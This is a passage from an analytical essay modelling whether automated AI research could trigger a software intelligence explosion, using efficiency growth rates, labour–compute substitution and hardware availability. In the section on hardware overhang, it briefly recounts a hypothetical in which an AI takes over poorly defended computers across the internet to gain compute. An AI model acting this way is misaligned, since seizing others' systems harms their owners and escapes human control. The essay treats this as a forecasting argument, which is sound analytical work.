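Ho expects that raising the rate of software progress from threefold to tenfold would increase existing estimates of r several times over. With the simple ratio, r only about doubles, because the growth rate rises from 1.10 to 2.30. Ho also gives a reason to lower r. Much of the measured progress may come from using a few old discoveries at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found, and more researchers would not reproduce that progress on fixed hardware. On balance, he considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before looking into the subject.

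Nearly all these figures are for training efficiency. But the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run depends on inference efficiency, the amount of useful work a trained model does per unit of compute. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model and leaves the compute needed to run it unchanged, the laboratory can't run any more copies. It can train a better model, but to estimate how much that helps, we need to know how ability converts into research output.

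Prices are the main evidence on inference efficiency, but they can be misleading. Tadepalli cites a finding that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and changes in pricing. Developers also use extra compute to train small models for longer, which makes them cheaper to run. According to an older estimate, cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep doing this.

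Tadepalli's preferred estimate of 3.2-fold a year leaves out hardware improvements and has a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. It is close to the threefold estimate for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also quotes a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the figures cover different periods and don't all describe the same kind of efficiency.

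Tadepalli combines the inference estimate with three estimates of training efficiency and gets an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year, or a growth rate of 0.92. One of the three includes only improvements whose benefit doesn't depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these raised efficiency 2.6-fold over 2012–2023, or about 9% a year. If that were the only progress available on fixed hardware, r would be around 0.1, compared with about 2.7 if efficiency rose tenfold each year. In Tadepalli's model, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the growth of research input would remove 11%.

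### What counts as research input

Tadepalli measures research input by laboratory staff. OpenAI's headcount has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, and data for several laboratories show similar growth of 2.4-fold. Across the sector, research and engineering staff grow by only about 23% a year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, r is 1.3 using OpenAI's staff growth and more than 5 using the sector's. The right choice of staff figure depends on how much of the leading laboratories' progress comes from discoveries made elsewhere.

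The threefold efficiency estimate covers 2012 to 2023, but the staff figures begin in late 2022, and Tadepalli's preferred inference estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025. Dividing rates from different periods is also hard to justify when the method already requires steady growth.

Laboratories also use far more compute for experiments than they did a few years ago. If that compute produced some of the discoveries, counting only staff makes r too high because it attributes all the discoveries to people. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under steady growth, the growth rate of research input should be an average of the growth rates of researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for AI systems that already help with the research, weighted by how much laboratories spend on each.

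Here is the calculation with staff alone:

1. Software efficiency improves threefold a year, a growth rate of 1.10.
2. Staff grows 2.3-fold a year, a growth rate of 0.85.
3. r = 1.10 / 0.85 = 1.29, so the loop accelerates.

To include experiments, we need the growth of compute and its share of spending. Ho and Whitfill use OpenAI's spending on compute, which grew 3.7-fold a year, a growth rate of 1.3. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which makes the compute share 59%. After counting only research staff, adding their shares in the company and using a broader definition of research, Ho and Whitfill get about 75%. They settle on roughly two-thirds. The calculation becomes:

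1. Research input grows at (2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85) = 1.15.
2. r = 1.10 / 1.15 = 0.96, so the loop slows down.

The conclusion has changed although the software data are the same, but an r of 0.96 is too close to one to give much confidence in it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, reports in November 2026 that compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. With everything else the same, OpenAI's rate gives an r of 1.08 and Anthropic's gives 0.91. Both rates may also be poor guides to how fast research compute is growing, since AI companies use a lot of compute to serve customers.

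Growth in spending can also understate growth in compute. If each dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power every year, the 3.7-fold growth in spending means 4.8-fold growth in compute, and r falls to 0.83. Counting AI systems that help with research would lower r further, because their use has grown quickly.

Holding hardware fixed requires a larger correction. The return of 0.96 applies when staff and compute grow together, but in a software-only loop, AI systems add labour while the stock of chips stays the same. If labour accounts for a third of research input and can partly substitute for compute, the return falls to a third of 0.96, or 0.32. The table repeats this calculation for other rates of software progress. The next section examines whether labour can substitute for compute in this way.

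| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and compute | r with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.08 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 3-fold | 1.29 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 2.71 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 60-fold | 4.82 | 3.56 | 1.19 |

On these assumptions, software would have to improve more than 30-fold a year for the loop to accelerate on fixed hardware. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, which isn't enough, even though it gives an r of 2 when compute is treated as an input that can grow.

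Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them, as Eth and Davidson argue. This doesn't justify raising the numbers in the last column, because the compute needed per experiment also fell during the years the data cover, and the measured rate of software progress already includes the benefit.

Davidson and Houlden raise a better objection, suggesting that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with laboratories' compute, so the number of such experiments a laboratory can run hasn't risen. If we measure experimental input by that number, it hasn't grown, so the extra staff account for all the growth in research input, and r with compute fixed returns to 1.29. This is why they lower their estimate by only a quarter for the lack of extra compute, from 4 to 3, whereas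 the calculation with total compute lowers r by three-quarters, from 1.29 to 0.32.

### Separating labour from compute

More years of the same data would not settle this disagreement, because staff and compute have grown together. Let α be labour's share of research input, so that compute's share is 1 − α. For steady growth, the return with compute fixed is:

r with compute fixed = α × g_A / (α × g_L + (1 − α) × g_K)

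Here g_L is the growth rate of staff and g_K is the growth rate of compute for experiments. The growth rates above give 1.29 at α = 1, 0.51 at α = 1/2, 0.32 at α = 1/3, and zero at α = 0. All four values fit the history equally well, because there is only one observed rate of software progress and at least two unknowns.

Ho and Whitfill choose α based on budget shares. In a competitive market, a company that divides its budget optimally spends on each input in proportion to that input's elasticity. But AI laboratories may not know the best division, and they compete for a few hundred well-known researchers and a limited supply of chips. They may also buy compute now for research they expect to do later. The budget share is a sensible first guess at α, but it does not measure what would happen to progress if compute stopped growing.

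Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data, and they propose running experiments. One experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better training data. Existing analyses compare published models that differ in many ways at once, whereas an experimenter could control both the algorithm and the training data. If most of the progress came from training data, Ho and Whitfill might consider an explosion less likely. They add that AI systems could improve training data too, for example by filtering it or writing more varied problems.

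Another proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each researcher improves the software. Randomizing the budgets would keep better researchers from systematically getting more compute. Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers could make progress with small experiments, and compute would limit them less.

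The last of these tests checks a method at the largest scale, which takes as much compute as training a leading model, so few organisations could run it. One reader of the essay also doubted that experiments on past methods were the right approach, and preferred to study the tasks that AI would have to take over and what prevents it from doing them. That would help predict when automation will happen, but not whether progress accelerates afterwards.

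The companies already hold a cheaper source of information, and Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much they spend on experimental compute, by area of research and over time. If some areas had gained staff while others gained compute, outsiders could begin to separate the effects of the two, which is difficult when both rise together. However, managers probably give more compute to the most promising areas, so a randomised trial would still be more convincing.

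In a trial that assigns compute budgets at random, researchers with little compute can learn from colleagues who have more, which would make compute seem less important than it is. A trial lasting a few months also measures only how compute affects the current pace of progress. It can't measure how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is also needed to estimate r.

We can combine such a trial with the historical growth rates, though, and this would be enough. In interviews by the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, AI researchers guessed that they would make 40% slower progress with a tenth of the compute, as Davidson and Houlden report. That corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.22. Suppose a trial confirmed it, and a similar trial with teams of different sizes found an elasticity of 0.3 for labour, the value that Davidson and Houlden assume. With compute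 growing at 1.3 and staff at 0.85, steady progress of threefold a year then requires:

β = (0.3 × 0.85 + 0.22 × 1.3) / 1.10 = 0.49

With compute fixed, the return r is 0.3 / 0.49, or about 0.6, so the loop slows down. It would accelerate only if a tenfold cut in compute slowed the researchers by no more than about 12%, which is much less than they guessed. But if software has been improving tenfold a year, β is only about 0.24, and the same two trials would give an r of about 1.3.

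## Testing whether scarce inputs would stall the loop

The fixed-compute case in the previous section depends on labour keeping a constant share of research input, such as a third. That share may change once AI supplies the labour, because a laboratory could then have thousands of times as many researchers but no more chips for their experiments. If the extra researchers can't make progress without extra experiments, most of the added labour is wasted.

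### A thousand times the labour on the same chips

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many AI researchers one developer could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while leading companies now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. They assume that an AI as good as an expert researcher would need about as much computing power as today's systems, but even if it needed a hundred times as much, the workforce would still be very large.

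Economists usually combine labour, L, and compute for experiments, K, with the constant-elasticity production function:

research output = (α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here α is the weight on labour and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is one, the formula becomes L^α × K^(1 − α), and labour's share of research input stays constant however much labour there is. The previous section's calculations with compute fixed use this case, as do those in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

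Suppose that labour and compute both start at 1, with equal weights, and that labour then grows a thousandfold. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so L^ρ falls to 0.001 while K^ρ stays at 1. Their average is 0.5005, and raising it to the power −1 gives an output of about 2. The table repeats the calculation for other values of σ.

| σ | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with a million times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
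|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

When σ is below one, the scarcer input eventually limits total output. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, the ceiling at σ = 0.7 falls from 5 to 2.6, and the thousandfold increase at σ = 1 raises output only tenfold. Duplicated effort then reduces the effect on the speed of progress. At λ = 0.6, a 32-fold rise in research output makes software improve about eight times as fast.

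Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what σ does to the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration after AI can replace human researchers:

- If σ is above one, the condition is λ > β, or r > 1, as in the simple loop.
- If σ is exactly one, labour's weight reduces the strength of the loop, and the condition is α × λ > β.
- If σ is below one, research output has a ceiling, so growth can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

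Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because a constant team of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

A loop with σ below one can still accelerate for a while, but the acceleration may end long before output nears the ceiling. At σ = 0.83, labour's share of research input falls from 50% to 20% as labour grows a thousandfold. Progress accelerates only while r multiplied by this share exceeds one, so r must exceed 2 at the start and 5 by the end.

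### What laboratories bought as chips got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from what laboratories bought. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a laboratory that can easily replace one with the other should buy much more compute per employee. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, the ratio should hardly move. For a laboratory that minimises its costs, the production function implies:

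ln(compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The slope of this line is σ. The regression uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, with data for DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over this period, and compute per employee rose more than proportionally. The estimated σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 when Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in the data. At that value, halving the relative price of compute leads a laboratory to use six times as much of it per employee. Labour and compute would then be good substitutes, and a fixed stock of chips would not stop the loop.

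Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. The input is therefore the number of such experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. (The formula also includes a constant for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, but this doesn't affect the estimate of σ.) These experiments have become more expensive. If the price of compute halves while frontier models need ten times as much of it, a frontier-scale experiment costs five times as much. Laboratories nevertheless spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as we would expect if they couldn't replace the experiments with more staff. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from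 zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing extra.

So an input that laboratories bought more and more of was getting cheaper in one version and more expensive in the other. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of frontier training runs to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changes drastically. On the other hand, the first version has better data.

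The main weakness is the figure for research compute. Whitfill and Wu set it to a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report that OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was a third of its spending on training. This makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant by assumption, although the second regression is meant to show how laboratories adjust that number when the price of such experiments changes. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason. One of the regression's explanatory variables is also the training compute from which they calculated research compute, which partly explains why it accounts for 98% of the variation in research compute per employee.

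Other data are rough too. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each company used. Causation could run the other way if, for example, researchers became more productive with compute and their wages rose as a result. Using local wages for skilled workers to correct for this barely changes the first estimate and moves the second to 0.13.

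They describe the results of their other checks as qualitatively similar. The estimate from the second version does stay close to zero or below it throughout, but the estimate from the first is less stable. With data from 2020 onwards, it is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so values below one are well within the range of error. With a different way of calculating the price of compute, it is 0.89, which is below the threshold of one but so close to it that the ceiling with equal weights would be roughly 300 times the starting output.

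### Smaller, cheaper and better-chosen experiments

Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier argued for a bottleneck by citing a study of American manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. They argued that a value this low would make a software-only explosion stall before efficiency had improved even tenfold. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote two of the reports discussed earlier, replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note.

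Davidson doubts that the manufacturing figure carries over. In such studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to one, perhaps because businesses eventually find production methods that suit the inputs they have. Factories may take decades to reorganise, but he thinks fast AI researchers might need only days or weeks. In principle, they could even do a neural network's arithmetic themselves instead of running the experiment, though he accepts that this would be hopelessly impractical.

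As in his earlier report (Eth and Davidson), he also points out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software progress doubles the number of experiments along with the number of AI researchers, neither input is fixed, so research output has no ceiling and doubles whatever the value of σ.

But this doesn't make r any larger, because the compute needed per experiment also fell during the years the data cover. In the previous section's example, software efficiency grew at 1.10, staff at 0.85 and compute for experiments at 1.3, so the number of experiments grew at 1.3 + 1.10 = 2.4. With two-thirds of the weight on experiments, total research input grew at 1.88, and r is 1.10/1.88, or about 0.58. Using less compute per experiment removes the hard limit, but on these figures the loop still slows down because ideas get harder to find.

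Sceptics can also answer that only experiments near the frontier matter, and that better algorithms don't provide more of them. As Chan and colleagues note, in Whitfill and Wu's second version an efficiency gain reduces the compute needed for the experiment and for the frontier training run by the same proportion, so the gain cancels out. A laboratory could avoid this by holding its best model at a fixed level of ability for a time and using better software to reduce the compute needed to train it. It could then run more and more experiments at full scale, but it would delay the gains in ability that larger effective training runs would bring.

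Davidson has two answers to the sceptics. First, researchers might be able to extrapolate from experiments that use a smaller and smaller fraction of a laboratory's compute. Second, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen considerably. If such experiments were a bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

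The history is good evidence that frontier-scale experiments were not the main limit, but weaker evidence about whether they would limit a laboratory with a thousand times as much labour. When σ is near zero, the scarcer input limits the pace of progress, and until now that input may have been researchers.

How far researchers can trust small experiments is partly an empirical question. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports, based on a literature review and some small-scale tests, that the largest algorithmic advances have historically needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't simply scale them up from smaller versions. This fits with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows with scale. But scaling laws are themselves extrapolations from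 small models, and better research might extend such methods to new algorithms. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Eth as well as researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed and say that settling the question will take more data.

AIs doing research could also save compute by thinking harder about which ideas to test, designing more informative tests, and stopping each one as soon as the result is clear. Studies of σ usually measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In the Forethought note, Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. This suggests that skill matters a lot even with the same chips. But it is a guess by eight people about differences between humans, and we don't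 know how much more researchers better than any human would add. Critics would add that the experiments still have to be run, and that each new idea may take more experiments to find than the last.

Davidson also estimates σ from the maximum speed-up it implies. If σ were 0.7, trillions of superintelligent researchers with today's chips could make software progress only about five or six times as fast. He finds a limit below 10 implausible and a limit below 30 somewhat implausible. A limit of at least 30 puts σ between about 0.83 and 1, assuming equal weights on research labour and compute. He bases this view on the savings listed above and on conversations with AI researchers, but concedes that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

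Within that range, he says, bottlenecks make little difference until AI labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. This seems to understate their effect. At σ = 0.83, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research output sixfold, compared with tenfold at σ = 1. The gap grows to a factor of three after a thousandfold increase and 16 after a hundred-thousandfold increase. The loop also weakens from the start as labour's share falls, unless the number of experiments grows too. Overall, he estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, which is compatible with compute being a serious constraint.

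### Data and coordination

Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can instead generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. This method partly suits AI research, since an AI can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. It suits biology less well, because checks there are slow and expensive. A loop could therefore keep improving AI's ability to do AI research while running short of data in other fields.

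A very large workforce also has to divide up its work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the tools for splitting, coordinating and recombining research as a separate input. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work on one project. Useful research is then limited by the number of researchers or by how much work these tools can handle, whichever is smaller. Researchers have usually been the scarcer of the two, but that could change if a laboratory suddenly has millions of them. Long training runs could add a separate delay, which depends on how long each round takes.

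### When AI can do only some of the research

All the calculations so far assume an AI that can do everything a human researcher does. Tadepalli instead models an AI that can do only some research tasks, with a share that grows over time.

He divides research into many tasks that all contribute to the result. A fixed number of human researchers can do any of these tasks, while AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips can do only some. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much output a unit of compute produces on those tasks. These definitions differ a little from everyday usage, because a model that starts writing better code with the same compute has gained efficiency rather than capability. Capability rises only when AI can take over a task that previously needed a human.

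Here σ measures how well extra output on one task can make up for less output on another. It is below one because the tasks are complements. Tadepalli uses 0.61, from an Epoch AI model of economic automation, because nobody has estimated σ for AI research.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers. The table gives its research output as the number of human researchers who would produce the same amount without AI. The first column of results assumes that the laboratory's chips supply as much labour as 9,000 researchers, and the second assumes that AI has become 100 times as efficient.

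| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to 9,000 researchers | AI labour equal to 900,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,200 | 5,800 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 870,000 |

In the top row, AI becomes 100 times as efficient, but research output rises by less than 40%. The automated half of the work is soon finished, and progress then depends on how fast humans can do the rest. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who studied how slow-growing sectors come to dominate an economy's costs.

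In the first column, raising the share from 90% to 99% gains nothing, because at 90% the laboratory can already spread its 10,000 researchers' worth of labour evenly over all the tasks. AI that can do more kinds of work only spreads the same chips over more tasks. Large gains require both capability and efficiency to rise.

### Two conditions for acceleration

Software progress still follows the research equation, so growth accelerates only if a 1% improvement in the level of technology, A, speeds up research by more than β%. Tadepalli assumes that the same 1% improvement raises efficiency by η% (eta) and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ% (mu).

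If the human-only tasks never held anything up, research output would eventually grow in line with the amount of AI labour, or by η%. After the penalty for duplicated effort, the speed of research rises by λ × η%. The first condition is therefore:

λ × η > β

Now suppose that AI labour is unlimited, so that human-only tasks set the pace. If these tasks make up a share h of the research and there are L human researchers, output can't exceed:

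L × h^(−1/(1 − σ))

If research needed all tasks in fixed proportions (σ = 0), halving h would double this ceiling, because people could put twice as much work into each remaining task. At σ = 0.61, abundant output on the automated tasks makes up for part of the shortage elsewhere, and halving h raises the ceiling almost sixfold. When h shrinks by μ%, the ceiling rises by μ/(1 − σ)%, which gives the second condition:

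λ × μ / (1 − σ) > β

Dividing each left-hand side by β gives an efficiency return and a capability return, which can be read like r. If cumulative research doubles, the efficiency return is the number of times AI labour doubles, and the capability return is the number of times the human ceiling doubles. In the long run, the smaller return determines whether growth accelerates, so both have to exceed one.

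In this model AI never takes over every research task, but acceleration can continue for ever if the part left to people shrinks fast enough. An explosion would therefore not have to wait for AI to take over the last task, though this assumes that no task is permanently out of AI's reach.

### What the calibration finds

The efficiency return is the 1.07 given in the previous section, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

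Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the growth of capability from METR's time horizons:

1. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year.
2. Software accounts for about 46% of this, which leaves 0.89.
3. Among METR's tasks with measured human completion times, the share of working hours in tasks longer than a given length falls roughly as that length to the power −1.31. Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The human-only share shrinks at a rate of 1.31 × 0.89, or about 1.16 a year.
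4. Dividing by 1 − σ = 0.39 and by staff growth of 0.86 gives a capability return of about 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

The third step is the most fragile. The fit relies on the 15 tasks longer than four hours, none of which took people more than 18.5 hours. If the fit starts at one hour instead, the exponent is 0.52, each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work, and the capability return falls to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero has a similar effect by itself. Either change leaves the return above one, but both together lower it to about 0.5. The method also assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer task, and that METR's tasks resemble AI research. METR's tasks have clearer goals than much real work, and most are scored automatically.

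To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency gave the lower return in 80% of draws, which he considers more robust than the 49% result.

The 49% is the share of draws that meet both conditions, and he warns that it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. It depends on the ranges he chose to span the evidence, and he thinks the data are too noisy to support a precise probability even for someone who accepts the model completely.

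Learning the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while learning the other five inputs together would remove only 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Learning the elasticity between tasks would remove only 2% of the uncertainty, because the capability return usually exceeds the threshold anyway.

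The model behind that small figure includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. Tadepalli leaves out the compute for training new models and the compute for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, so the figure does not mean that bottlenecks are unimportant. A real laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have to divide them among all three uses, leaving fewer to run researchers.

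The previous section's figures give a rough idea of how much the omission might matter. With efficiency growing at 0.92, two-thirds of research input coming from experimental compute, and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one between compute and labour, the efficiency return falls from 1.07 to about 0.27. It would fall much less if labour could easily replace experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's first version.

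The model also leaves out some things that would help the loop. If an AI chose research directions better than any human, the model would treat this only as greater efficiency at that task, although the AI's choices might also make everyone else's work more valuable. And if AI took over all the research, the capability condition would no longer apply, leaving only the efficiency condition, which held in 56% of the draws.

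## Modelling rented and purchased hardware

The ceilings in the previous section come from holding the stock of chips fixed. A single developer can often avoid them by renting or buying chips that others have been using. It can then run both more experiments and more AI researchers, so neither has to substitute for the other. The effect on growth depends on whether the developer gets extra compute once or keeps getting more because its AI keeps improving.

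### A one-off increase

Suppose AI does all the research and the laboratory has computing power K. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to both K and software efficiency, A. Putting this into the research equation gives:

growth rate = constant × K^λ × A^(λ − β)

Ten times the compute multiplies the growth rate by 10^λ, which is about four at λ = 0.6. The exponent on A doesn't depend on K, so r stays the same. If growth was already slowing down, it still slows down, but A follows the same path about four times as fast.

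If r = 0.8 and software is improving tenfold a year when the loop closes, having ten times the compute means that software improves about 320-fold in the first year instead of 7-fold. The growth rate still falls. After two years and two months, it is back to tenfold a year, and software is 10,000 times as efficient as at the start. Without the extra compute, software would have taken eight years and eight months to become that efficient. At r = 1.2, the extra compute makes the formula diverge after 13 months instead of four years and four months.

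### The hardware overhang

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a sudden gain in hardware could do more than this. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors, whose planned improvements to itself will take fifty years. The AI then either takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or finds a product with almost unlimited demand and rents a huge amount of computing power, using only half of it to pay the bills. People often call it a "hardware overhang" when far more hardware exists than the first such system needs.

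He suggested that 10,000 times the compute might make the system improve only ten times as fast. That corresponds to a λ of 0.25 and would shorten the fifty years to five. At λ = 0.6, the same hardware would make progress 250 times as fast and shorten the fifty years to about ten weeks.

Yudkowsky did not think this would help a program with a poor algorithm, even on a computer the size of the Moon. But he thought it could push a system that was already improving slowly past the threshold for an explosion, partly because every later improvement would apply to 10,000 times as much hardware and so would be more likely to lead to further improvements. He also compared the system to a uranium pile, where adding uranium can turn a dying reaction into a growing one.

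The first reason doesn't apply to the research equation. An improvement that doubles efficiency turns 10 AI researchers into 20, or 100,000 into 200,000. The second gain is larger in absolute terms, but both are 100%, and the threshold depends on the percentage gain. A larger pile has a higher multiplication factor because a neutron passes through more uranium before it can escape. An AI could cross the threshold in the same way only if r rose with compute, which is an extra assumption.

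This could be true, for instance if larger models can do research tasks that smaller ones can't, but the tenfold speed-up isn't evidence for it.

Extra compute can also start an acceleration without changing r, if humans still do part of the research. Suppose r is 1.2, and a laboratory's AI systems do as much research as its 1,000 human researchers. A 1% gain in software efficiency raises total research input by only 0.5%, so the strength of the loop is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and progress slows down. With ten times the compute, AI does the work of 10,000 researchers and supplies 91% of the research. The strength rises to 1.09, and progress accelerates. This works only if r is already above one and AI and human work are interchangeable. Extra compute would not have this effect in Yudkowsky's example, because the AI there works alone.

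### How much hardware is left to take

A system can increase its compute 10,000-fold only if it starts with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute that exists. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 12 to 16 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip. Yudkowsky's system would therefore have to start with the equivalent of at most 1,600 H100s.

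The leading developers are far beyond that. The table shows what would happen if one of them obtained all 16 million, using estimates of their compute from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Compute, end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Share of world total | Largest possible increase | Speed-up of software progress at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% | 9 times | 3.8 times |
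| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% | 10 times | 4.0 times |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% | 13 times | 4.7 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% | 16 times | 5.3 times |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 4% | 26 times | 7.1 times |

These estimates are rough. The 90% range for Google DeepMind, for example, is 1.0 to 2.5 million. Still, no leading laboratory could increase its compute by anywhere near 10,000 times from existing chips.

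Actual deals are much smaller. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre (equivalent to about 300,000 H100s) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone adds about a quarter to the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If research gets its usual share of that compute, software progress speeds up by about 14%.

A laboratory could also take compute away from its customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, so moving all of it to research would make progress about 1.5 times as fast but lose the company most of its revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud companies run some of the models they sell on computers that the models' developers may be unable to reassign.

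### A loop through revenue

For a continuing loop, better AI has to keep bringing in more compute. Suppose compute grows as A to the power θ (theta), so that a 1% improvement in software leads to θ% more compute. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to A^(1 + θ), and the growth rate becomes:

growth rate = constant × A^(λ(1 + θ) − β)

Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive. Dividing by β turns this into:

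r × (1 + θ) > 1

At r = 0.8, θ has to exceed 0.25, so each doubling of software efficiency must bring in at least 19% more compute. At r = 0.5, compute has to grow by a larger percentage than software efficiency. If r is already above one, renting makes the loop accelerate faster.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition that contains the same two terms. In this simple case, their core loop has strength r, and the loop in which revenue buys research compute has strength r × θ. They add a third loop, in which revenue pays for larger training runs, and the more capable models that result earn more revenue. Including this third loop would lower the θ needed for acceleration. Their model can describe either the whole economy or one company, and they regard the company version as "self-evidently already occurring".

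We can split θ into the effect of better software on revenue and the effect of revenue on compute. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises revenue by φ% (phi), and the laboratory spends a constant share of its revenue on chips. If the price of chips stays the same, compute also grows by φ%, and θ = φ. But suppose the price rises by ψ% (psi) whenever the laboratory uses 1% more compute. Its spending is compute multiplied by price, so K^(1 + ψ) grows in proportion to A^φ, which gives:

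θ = φ / (1 + ψ)

Nobody has measured φ, but revenue growth allows a rough estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If software improves threefold a year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. Dividing the logarithm of revenue growth by that of effective compute growth, ln 3 / ln 13.5, gives a φ of about 0.42. This assumes that better models caused all the revenue growth, although some customers would probably have come anyway as people heard about the products.

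The table shows how the price response changes the result at r = 0.8.

| Rise in price for 1% more compute (ψ) | θ | r × (1 + θ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.42 | 1.14 | accelerates |
| 0.5% | 0.28 | 1.02 | just accelerates |
| 1% | 0.21 | 0.97 | slows down |
| No more chips at any price | 0 | 0.80 | slows down |

The loop stops accelerating once ψ passes about 0.7, when doubling the laboratory's compute would raise the price by around 60%.

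### One laboratory and all of them together

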